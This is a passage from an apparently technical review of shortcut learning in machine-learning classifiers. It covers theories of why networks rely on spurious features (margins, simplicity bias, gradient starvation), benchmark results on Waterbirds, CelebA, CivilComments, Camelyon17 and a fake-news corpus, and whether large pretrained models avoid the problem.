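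A smaller calculation shows what happened. It uses 1,000 examples, 10 of them in the minority group, with the same core feature and shortcut. Instead of the shared noise, each example has one unique feature with a value of 10, like a typing error that occurs in a single review. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of only 0.1 gives all 990 majority examples a margin of 1. That weight misclassifies the 10 minority examples, but small weights on their unique features can correct them.

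The max-margin classifier combines these methods. It gives the core feature a weight of 0.29 and the shortcut a weight of 0.07, and the sum of its squared weights is only 0.29. Since the shortcut's values are ten times larger than the core feature's, the shortcut contributes about 0.70 to the score, while the core feature contributes 0.29. A new minority example has none of the memorized features, so its margin is 0.29 − 0.70 = −0.41 and the classifier mislabels it.

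Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut outweighs the core feature in their setting if the minority group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, there are enough noise features relative to that group's size, and the shortcut's values are large enough. The last condition matters because, in the smaller calculation, the classifier would rely almost entirely on the core feature if the shortcut and the unique features had values of 1 instead of 10.

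### Testing the explanation with a different loss

Cross-entropy loss always falls as the margin grows, so margins can differ widely between examples. Relying on a shortcut raises the margins of the majority group and lowers those of the minority group. Puli and colleagues therefore studied training that aims for equal margins. They prove that in their linear task, if there are more examples than features, a classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the core feature.

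They tried four "margin-control" losses. One adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score. Another follows cross-entropy until the margin reaches a threshold, then rises. In the linear task, these losses gave nearly perfect test accuracy. In a version of the task with a neural network, they reached 100%, while ordinary training did worse than chance. On three standard benchmarks, they raised worst-group accuracy by roughly 5 to 10 points.

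The linear results are strong evidence for the explanation because the researchers changed only the loss. The benchmark results are weaker evidence because Puli and colleagues averaged them over only two training runs, and the proof about equal margins doesn't cover networks with more parameters than examples, which can give every example the same margin in many different ways. Adjusting the step size and the penalty on large weights also changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points on one benchmark. Puli and colleagues argue that these settings also work by keeping margins from growing too far. The best model from ordinary training had similar losses in both groups, which supports their argument.

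### Simplicity bias

In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the shortcut and the core feature are equally simple, but usually the shortcut is simpler. For example, a green background is easier to detect than the shape of a cow, and a director's name is easier to detect than sarcasm.

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to determine the label. The networks relied on the digit alone. Randomizing the digits reduced accuracy to about chance, while randomizing the vehicles made almost no difference. They also proved that a network can learn a linear function before a nonlinear one, in the first pass through the data.

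Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature first. If α is the majority group's share of the data, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, the condition is

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The spurious feature has to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature with a 90% majority, and five times as strong with a 60% majority. The same factor, 2α − 1, sets the spurious feature's early growth in Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis. The proof uses a linear approximation of the network and covers only early training. Fazla and Hashemi also measured the order of learning directly, by giving a network photographs of landbirds with the bird and the background separated. The network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to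 the bird.

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias explains only what a network learns first, not why it fails to learn the better feature later, when it has plenty of training left.

### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Gradient Starvation* that classifiers rely on shortcuts because they learn little else from examples that a shortcut already fits. An example changes the weights in proportion to the classifier's error on it, and that error is small once the shortcut fits the example.

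Suppose a logistic regression has 900 majority and 100 minority training examples. At the start, it predicts a probability of 0.5 for every example, so each has an error of 0.5 and contributes that amount to the gradient for the core feature's weight, for a total of 500. Suppose that after learning the shortcut, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.99 in the majority group and 0.01 in the minority group. The majority examples then contribute 9 and the minority examples 99, so the total falls from 500 to 108.

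Nearly all of what remains comes from the minority group. If the network then memorizes the minority examples, as in Puli and colleagues' account, the total falls to about 10 and the network may never rely on the core feature as much as on the shortcut. Shah and colleagues' images had no minority group, so nothing in the data could correct a network once it had learned the digits.

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalizing the square of the score as a remedy. This is one of the four losses that Puli and colleagues tested, so its success supports both explanations. Puli and colleagues point out that their linear task violates an assumption needed for the proof behind gradient starvation, yet the penalty still works there. This favours the explanation based on margins, at least for linear models.

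### Why a larger model can do worse

Enlarging a network usually raises its average accuracy, but Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that it can lower accuracy on the worst-performing group. The drop occurred when they made models much larger than needed to fit every training example, even when they gave the minority group extra weight.

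They attribute the effect to a tendency to memorize as few examples as possible. Suppose that in 1,000 reviews, the director's name predicts the right label 950 times and the tone 800 times. A model large enough to fit every review can rely on tone and memorize 200 exceptions, or rely on the name and memorize 50. It will tend to rely on the name. A small model can't memorize those 50 exceptions, so if they carry extra weight in training, it can reduce the loss only by relying more on tone.

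This also explains why discarding data can work better than weighting it. If we keep all 50 minority reviews and only 50 of the majority ones, the name is right for 50 of the 100 reviews. If the tone is still right for 80, relying on tone leaves 20 exceptions, compared with 50 for the name, so tone is now the better choice even for a large model.

In Sagawa and colleagues' theoretical model, as in this example, the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature adds information. Puli and colleagues' experiment shows that a shortcut can dominate without either condition and without a very large model. Extra parameters can make the problem worse, but they are not its only cause.

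### A proof for a nonlinear network

Most of these proofs concern linear models, or approximations that treat a network as linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small neural network without that simplification. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each step from a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set.

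Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, called exclusive or (XOR), is the core feature. Neither of these numbers predicts the label by itself, so no linear classifier can learn the rule. The third number is the spurious feature, which matches the label except in a minority group that makes up a share λ of the data. The remaining numbers are random. The core feature determines the label, but the spurious feature is simpler.

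The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The average of these results is the network's score. Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn XOR when there is no spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow what happens when there is one:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as its output weight. A neuron with two positive weights raises the score when the feature is +1, and a neuron with two negative weights lowers it when the feature is −1. Either way, the score now follows the spurious feature.
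2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow too, at a similar percentage rate, but the spurious weights also receive a fixed addition at each step that is larger by a factor of about √d. With 10,000 inputs, this is a hundredfold advantage. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the spurious feature.
3. During the rest of training, the majority examples have large positive margins and the minority examples have negative margins of about the same size. Growth of the spurious weights slows down but doesn't stop. The majority examples now contribute very little to learning XOR, and their contribution shrinks exponentially as their margins grow.

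By the main theorem, accuracy tends to 1 in the majority group and 0 in the minority group as d increases. This holds after as much training as the network would have needed to learn XOR alone. The last phase resembles gradient starvation, but here it follows from the ordinary training of a nonlinear network.

The theorem requires the minority share λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. Otherwise the minority examples eventually stop the spurious weights from growing. This happens when the average margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), because the errors in the minority group then balance the remaining gains in the majority group. For λ = 20%, that margin is 1.4.

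The network can still learn XOR later. In a simplified model with a single neuron, the weights for XOR grow exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority share. The rate is 0.44 for a 20% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so learning is about five times slower with the smaller minority. LaBonte and Muthukumar haven't proved this for a full network, but in their simulations with 100 inputs, networks did learn XOR when the minority share was large enough, and eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons specialized in XOR while others kept the spurious feature.

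### How much data a better rule needs

LaBonte and Muthukumar vary the minority share. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead ask how the number of training examples affects which feature a network uses. They compare learning to sending someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, when the recipient already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels and then supplies the information that the rule leaves out. For N examples, the total length is

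description of the rule + N × average bits per label

A simple rule has a short description but may leave more to supply for each label. Suppose there are three rules:

| Rule | Description (bits) | Bits per label | Shortest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.50 | Below 2,250 examples |
| Core feature | 1,000 | 0.10 | From 2,250 to 80,000 examples |
| Core feature and complex local cues | 5,000 | 0.05 | Above 80,000 examples |

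The core rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.4 bits per label, so it is the better choice beyond 900/0.4 = 2,250 examples. If the shortcut were more reliable and needed only 0.20 bits per label, the core rule would save only 0.1 bits per label and would be the better choice beyond 9,000 examples.

Above 80,000 examples, complicated cues specific to the places where the data came from become worth learning. They help only because the core feature leaves some uncertainty about the label. These cues may fail elsewhere, so more data can make a classifier less reliable after a shift.

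Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks change which features they rely on at the predicted points. They used images of digits in which shape was the core feature, colour was a simple shortcut, and watermarks were a complex cue. They estimated the length of each rule's description by shuffling all the other features and measuring how much extra loss a network incurred before it learned the rule. By this measure, a simple rule is one that a network can learn from few examples. They then trained networks on different amounts of the original image data.

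The predicted and observed change points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks moved gradually from one feature to another instead of switching at once. The match is impressive for a theory based on separate measurements of each feature, but it comes from one kind of artificial image. The theory also takes as given how easily a network learns each feature, so it can predict when a network will stop relying on colour without explaining why colour was easier to learn.

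### Does noise in training help?

Li and colleagues argue that the outcome also depends on batch size. They assume that a network has one group of neurons for the core feature and another for the shortcut, and they treat training as a game in which each example strengthens one group or the other. The examples whose loss falls most in one step lead others to strengthen the same group in the next.

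When every training step uses the whole dataset, the gain from strengthening a feature depends on which feature the examples strengthen on average. Early in training, most examples strengthen the shortcut, so training favors it. In small random batches, examples that strengthen the core feature are sometimes grouped together, and they then gain more. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, small batches lead all the examples to strengthen the core feature in the long run, while full batches lead them to strengthen the shortcut.

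In an experiment with coloured digits, networks trained with full batches and networks trained with batches of 128 both classified every training example correctly. Measurements of how each example would change the network clearly separated the examples by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with small ones. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of a shift, because the difference is small and the test images had the same correlation between colour and label as the training images. More directly, Li and colleagues report that reliance on the shortcut fell as they reduced the batch size and rose when they added noise to the images.

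LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem doesn't test this claim about small batches. Their network uses random batches and still learns the shortcut, but the theorem requires batches so large that the randomness has almost no effect.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The minority group, the examples that the shortcut gets wrong, matters in all these explanations. It limits the early growth of the weight on the spurious feature, and it supplies most of the gradient once the shortcut has fitted everything else. It also determines how many exceptions a network must memorize and, in the compression account, how many bits are still needed after using the shortcut.

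Studies differ on whether a shortcut has to be simpler than the core feature. It is simpler in Shah and colleagues' images and in the XOR task, and Murali and colleagues' results with stacked images also suggested that ease of learning matters. But Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues found that classifiers relied on shortcuts even when both features were linear. Puli and colleagues' shortcut had larger values, which made it easier to use in another sense. A feature can therefore be "easy" because it is a simple function, gives a strong signal, or can be learned from few examples, and a feature that is easy in one of these senses may not be easy in the others.

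The effect of longer training is also in dispute. With statistical skew, reliance on the spurious feature fades slowly, and in the XOR simulations a network can learn the core feature late in training. With geometric skew or memorized exceptions, more training only brings the classifier closer to a solution that uses the shortcut. Stopping early doesn't reliably avoid the problem either, because networks often learn the shortcut first.

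Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues both start from the preference for small weights, but they disagree about the significance of a positive weight on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the max-margin classifier puts some weight on the shortcut and still classifies every test example correctly. They consider reliance harmful when the shortcut outweighs the core feature, which is a stricter condition than the one in Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem.

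Some of these differences reflect different tasks rather than a real contradiction, and several mechanisms can act on one network at once. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that even in the simplest tasks, classifiers come to rely on spurious features in more than one way, and they leave open whether a single remedy could address them all.

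## How much accuracy is lost when a shortcut stops working?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points, depending on how completely the shortcut fails and whether researchers report average accuracy or accuracy on the worst group. In the director example, overall accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, although the classifier misclassified every negative review that named the director.

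### How four standard tests work

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land.

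The test set splits each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so it has enough minority examples to measure accuracy on them. To estimate average accuracy on data like the training set, the researchers weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training pictures. A classifier that recognized backgrounds perfectly but ignored the birds would score 95% on this average and 0% on both minority groups.

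In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the spurious feature because few of the men are blond. Blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples (0.9%), so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. The photographs are unaltered, but researchers chose which label and spurious feature to study.

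*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapted the other two tests from data that specialists had collected for practical purposes. CivilComments has about 448,000 comments on online articles, each rated toxic or non-toxic. The comments may mention any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A classifier can learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. The test measures accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity, and the lowest of these 16 figures is the worst-group accuracy.

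The task in Camelyon17 is to detect tumour tissue in small image patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The slides come from five hospitals, which stain tissue differently. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies validation data for choosing the training settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 302,436, 34,904 and 85,054 patches in these sets, respectively. Half the patches in each set show tumour, so a change in that proportion can't explain a loss of accuracy.

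### Scores after standard training

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained networks from scratch on all four datasets. With ERM, they got these results:

| Test | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% (worst group) | 56.6 |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% (worst group) | 41.9 |
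| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% (worst group) | 37.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% (new hospital) | 16.9 |

They chose each network by its accuracy on in-distribution data, without using the spurious feature, as someone who didn't know about the shortcut would have to do. Larger image networks did no better on Waterbirds.

Camelyon17 shows the smallest difference in the table, but it may matter most in practice. The error rate over all patches rises from 4.8% to 21.7%, which affects everyone who uses the classifier at the new hospital. On CelebA, the classifier gets about half of the worst group wrong. If that group is blond men, those errors add only about 0.4 points to the average error rate, as long as blond men remain as rare as in the training data.

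### Pretraining and the length of training

Sagawa and colleagues started from a pretrained network, one that had already learned from a large general collection of photographs. They then trained it on Waterbirds and CelebA in three ways, all using ERM:

| Training | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fitted the training data | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
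| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

On Waterbirds, the pretrained network reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, nearly twice the 32.2% that Li and colleagues got by training from scratch. This is probably because a new network learns little from 4,795 pictures about what distinguishes a duck from a crow. A network that can already tell many kinds of object apart needs fewer examples to learn the core feature.

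On CelebA, Li and colleagues also tried a network pretrained on 1.2 million other labelled photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories. It did better than the networks they had trained from scratch. They add that the pretraining task contained few spurious correlations that would matter for classifying hair colour.

But pretraining doesn't guarantee a higher score. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues reached with a pretrained network was 41.1%, while Li and colleagues reached 50.5% with a network trained from scratch. This may be because Li and colleagues chose networks using a measure that gives blond and dark-haired people equal weight, which favours networks that recognize blond hair well. Comparisons between pretrained networks and those trained from scratch are therefore more reliable within one study than between studies.

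The length of training matters just as much. After one pass through Waterbirds, the network's accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% of a classifier that uses only the background. Further training raised average accuracy by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by 53. This fits the evidence that networks often learn the shortcut first. A worst-group accuracy reported for ERM on Waterbirds is therefore hard to interpret without the training details.

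### Are the new data simply harder?

A lower score on new data doesn't prove that the change in the data caused the loss, because the new examples may be harder for any classifier, even one trained on similar examples. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data.

One comparison used networks trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Networks trained on images from some countries scored 49.6% on images from others. When the training set also included images from those other countries, the score on the same kind of test image was 63.3%. The difference of 13.7 points is a reasonable estimate of the accuracy lost to the shift, because the test images were equally difficult in both cases.

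The same check can show that shift did not cause a gap in accuracy. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon really had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between places. Training separate models on the groups and places with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, so they suspect that the data for those groups are noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

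The usual comparison for Camelyon17 is between different patches from different hospitals, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from slides that are harder to read.

### Word overlap and edited reviews

Some of the best-known language tests use sentences written to make a particular shortcut fail. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models relied on three rules of thumb, each of which usually works:

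- The second sentence follows if all its words occur in the first. This fails for "The critic was praised by the director" and "The critic praised the director".
- It follows if it is an unbroken stretch of the first. This fails for "The director near the critic laughed" and "The critic laughed".
- It follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails for "If the film flopped, the studio closed" and "The film flopped".

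Their test set, HANS, contains many pairs for which these rules give the wrong answer. BERT, then one of the best language models, did very poorly on it after training on a standard inference dataset. RoBERTa later also did poorly in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, described above, though unusual grammar in the test sentences may have caused some of its errors.

Sagawa and colleagues measured a related shortcut in an existing dataset, the large inference dataset MultiNLI. Words such as "never" and "nobody" often appear there when the second sentence contradicts the first. The smallest group of examples has such a word but no contradiction, and makes up 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the group where it did worst.

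Kaushik and colleagues (2020) studied sentiment classification using film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion. An edited review might replace "brilliant" with "tedious" but keep the director's name. A classifier that used only the unchanged words would label both versions the same, so it would get exactly half of the combined set right, however well it had scored on the originals alone. Koh and colleagues note that training on such edited data can also make models more robust.

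### Planted cues in reviews

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data and reverse it in the test data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added the word "honestly" to Yelp business reviews. In training, the word appeared in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. One test set kept this pattern, and another reversed it, so that every one-star review contained the word.

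They planted other cues by having a language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual style, or by combining opinions about different qualities of a beer. These are some of the results for BERT, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Planted cue | Accuracy with the cue as in training | Accuracy with the cue changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of Yelp reviews | "Honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% |
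| Star rating of Yelp reviews | Formal or casual style | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Emotion in short texts | "Honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Emotion in short texts | Formal or casual style | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Rating of a beer's feel in the mouth | Opinion of its smell | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The emotion task has four classes, so 20.3% is worse than random guessing. The 71-point loss is so large partly because the cue helped the classifier in the first test and misled it in the second. If the cue had simply become uninformative, accuracy would probably have fallen less. Weaker correlations in training led to smaller losses in most cases.

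Zhou and colleagues give "Spielberg" in film reviews as an example of this kind of shortcut, but a director's name is much rarer than their planted word. Their experiments show how far a classifier can come to rely on an irrelevant word when the word is common and strongly correlated with the label. (Larger language models usually lost less, with some exceptions.)

### Hospital markers in medical images

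The hospital where a patient is treated can predict whether they have a disease. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers in the images instead of the condition of the lungs. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals. The finding comes from Zech and colleagues (2018), whose work researchers often cite as evidence that such networks fail at new hospitals.

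A marker that identifies the hospital can be useful to a classifier in training. Suppose two hospitals each supply X-rays of 1,000 patients, and 300 patients at one hospital have pneumonia but only 10 at the other. In the combined data, a classifier that recognized only the hospital would rank a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without it 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, or at a third one with different markers, it would do no better than chance.

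Delzer and Bender mention networks that detected cancer in tissue slides from staining patterns that happened to accompany malignant samples. On the Camelyon17 dataset, Koh and colleagues' networks scored 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a new hospital, a loss of 22.9 points. Li and colleagues' later networks lost 16.9 points.

When Koh and colleagues repeated the training, accuracy at the new hospital varied widely around its average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so two networks trained in the same way could easily differ by 9 points. Staining is probably the main difference between the hospitals, but we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the loss it causes.

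### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a widely used collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. All the genuine articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from other publishers. A classifier can therefore separate the two groups by source without judging whether an article is true.

The name "Reuters" was an obvious clue, appearing in 99.2% of genuine articles and 0.04% of fake ones. The subject label was another. The two classes had different labels, so a classifier that saw only the label made no mistakes. With a simple random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

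Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, but a linear classifier still reached 99.1% accuracy. Many other stylistic features remained, such as the frequent use of "said" in genuine articles and "featured image" in fake ones. In a test with a slightly weaker classifier, deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered the score only from 0.981 to 0.926.

These scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are really fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier flags:

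F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others. The genuine training articles, for example, were about politics, and the genuine test articles were world news. F1 fell from 0.990 to 0.807. But the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46.1% to 11.9%, which lowers precision even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. When Verma sampled the test articles so that 46.1% were fake again, F1 was 0.943.

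Verma concludes that most of the fall came from the changed class shares and a decision threshold that no longer suited them. The reported results are detailed enough to calculate the missing combination, in which only the class shares change:

| | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on familiar subjects | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Error rates on new subjects | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The change in the shares of fake and genuine articles would by itself have lowered F1 by less than 2 points. After the move to new subjects, it lowered F1 by nearly 14 points, because the classifier now flagged about 5.5% of genuine articles as fake instead of 0.6%, and these false alarms greatly reduce precision when most articles are genuine. A test on later articles supports this explanation. Only 11.3% of them were fake, but the error rates hardly changed and F1 was still 0.977.

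Verma measured the loss of discriminating power separately, using average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision depends on the class shares, although Verma treats it as independent of them, since random ranking would score about 0.46 on the original mixture and 0.12 on the new one. AUC, the chance that a fake article gets a higher score than a genuine one, doesn't depend on the class shares. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, so the classifier still ranked articles very well, though it made ranking errors about 25 times as often.

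DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the linear classifier on the training subjects but much worse on new ones. Its F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.259, and it flagged about 77% of genuine articles as fake. Matching the shares of fake and genuine articles raised F1 only to 0.689. The model had scored 0.9995 on validation data from the training subjects, so validation did not reveal the problem. Its average precision also fell below the linear classifier's in all five of Verma's training runs, though Verma tested only one kind of pretrained model and did not search for better settings.

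Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and all of them were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement true. This is strong evidence that the original scores didn't reflect an ability to recognize false claims. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles average about 415.

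### How representative are these tests?

Artificial tests make it easier to identify what caused a drop in accuracy. In Waterbirds, researchers control the backgrounds and know how often they match the birds. But a method that works on artificial shifts may not work on natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but less robust on satellite images.

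Natural tests can also exaggerate the problem because researchers choose them for their large losses. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in their collection only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance. They left out several realistic shifts that did little harm, including changes of location in images for self-driving cars. They also tested sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews from different product categories and periods, and on Yelp reviews from different users and periods. Many of these shifts caused only modest losses.

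Those reviews are closer to ordinary film reviews than most of the standard tests are. Results on them suggest that a classifier of full reviews often stays accurate, at least on average, when the reviews come from a new period or a new group of writers. The Amazon test that Koh and colleagues did include measures accuracy for individual reviewers. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the reviewer at the tenth percentile it was 53.8%. The gap was similar for reviewers who had contributed to the training data, so it came mainly from differences between reviewers, not from some of them being new.

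A low worst-group score may also have little to do with a shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a way to check. They train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, which discourages reliance on the spurious feature. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

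K = log [P(correct labels | weighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model)]

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps considerably. A K near or below zero suggests that something else makes the group difficult. The table also shows how much ERM's accuracy varies between groups:

| Test | K | Standard deviation of accuracy across groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 |
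| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 |
| NICO++ (objects in different settings) | −0.47 | 11.1 |

By this measure, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments test reliance on shortcuts. In ImageNetBG, the worst group is barely worse than the others. MultiNLI and NICO++ have groups with low accuracy, but the spurious feature may not be the main reason. This helps to explain why remedies rank differently across the tests. For example, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

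K also has limits, because it depends on accurate records of the spurious feature and on whether weighting works for the model. As a check, Bell and colleagues made a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and the copy had the same K as the original.

Even a valid test can make the problem look easier to manage than it is. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set as well as the test set, so anyone choosing between models can see which ones fail on the minority groups. They warn that the choice would be harder if the validation set resembled the training data. Delzer and Bender tested methods in that situation, using little data and a very strong spurious correlation in both the training and validation sets. Their validation sets contained too few minority examples to reliably identify the best model or training settings.

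## Do large pretrained models avoid the problem?

Many current systems learn from billions of web pages or pictures before people use them for a task with little or no further training. Such models should rely less on shortcuts because varied data break many accidental correlations. For example, a name that appears only in praise on one website also appears in complaints, interviews and plot summaries elsewhere. A model trained on sketches, X-rays and night-time photographs should also seldom receive an input that is out-of-distribution.

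Collecting more web data doesn't remove a correlation that holds across the whole web. If most photographed cows stand on grass, a larger collection contains more photos of cows on beaches, but they make up the same share of all cow photos.

### Has the model generalized, or seen it before?

CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, learned to match web pictures to their captions. To classify a picture, people write a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description whose internal representation is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the task. CLIP recognized objects in sketches and paintings far better than networks trained only on photographs, so it seemed to generalize to new styles.

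Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked whether CLIP had simply seen such pictures in training. They built a filter to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, then trained new CLIP models on sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
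| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on them by more than half. An earlier study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), had removed the training images most similar to the test images and found that CLIP still did well. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions. Broad training data therefore help largely by making fewer inputs out-of-distribution.

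### What fine-tuning can undo

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on data for a particular task. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, conclude that pretraining helps with inputs unlike the fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases within those data.

Logistic regression shows why. A review changes only the weights of the words it contains, so a word that never occurs in the fine-tuning reviews keeps its weight from pretraining. But if "Spielberg" occurs there mostly in praise, fine-tuning moves its weight to whatever value fits those reviews best, wherever it started. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a general version. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at

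final weights = w* + the part of the starting weights that the fine-tuning data can't affect

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data.

To test this on neural networks, they altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the shifts introduced no new kinds of image. In one, a colour tint predicted the label only in training, and in the other, the proportion of images in each class changed. The other two shifts added unseen random tints or upside-down pictures. They compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on the original data. Pretraining gave a clear advantage on the unseen tints and upside-down pictures, and almost none on the other two shifts.

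The case of the director's poor films is a shift that involves nothing new, because the training data already contained complaints that name the director, although they were rare. Waterbirds seems to be an exception, since pretraining nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, but that comparison didn't adjust for the pretrained network's higher average accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover a network that fits every training example, because such a network's loss has no minimum.

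With pretraining, a small, clean dataset can be enough to produce a robust model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 64 CelebA pictures in which gender didn't predict hair colour. The resulting model was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole dataset. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that ImageNet classifiers with broader pretraining relied less on spurious features, though they lost part of that advantage during fine-tuning.

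### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used the models zero-shot, without further training, so any shortcuts came from pretraining. They tested the models on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image shows a city or country car pasted onto a background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, and both the background and the object can mislead a model.

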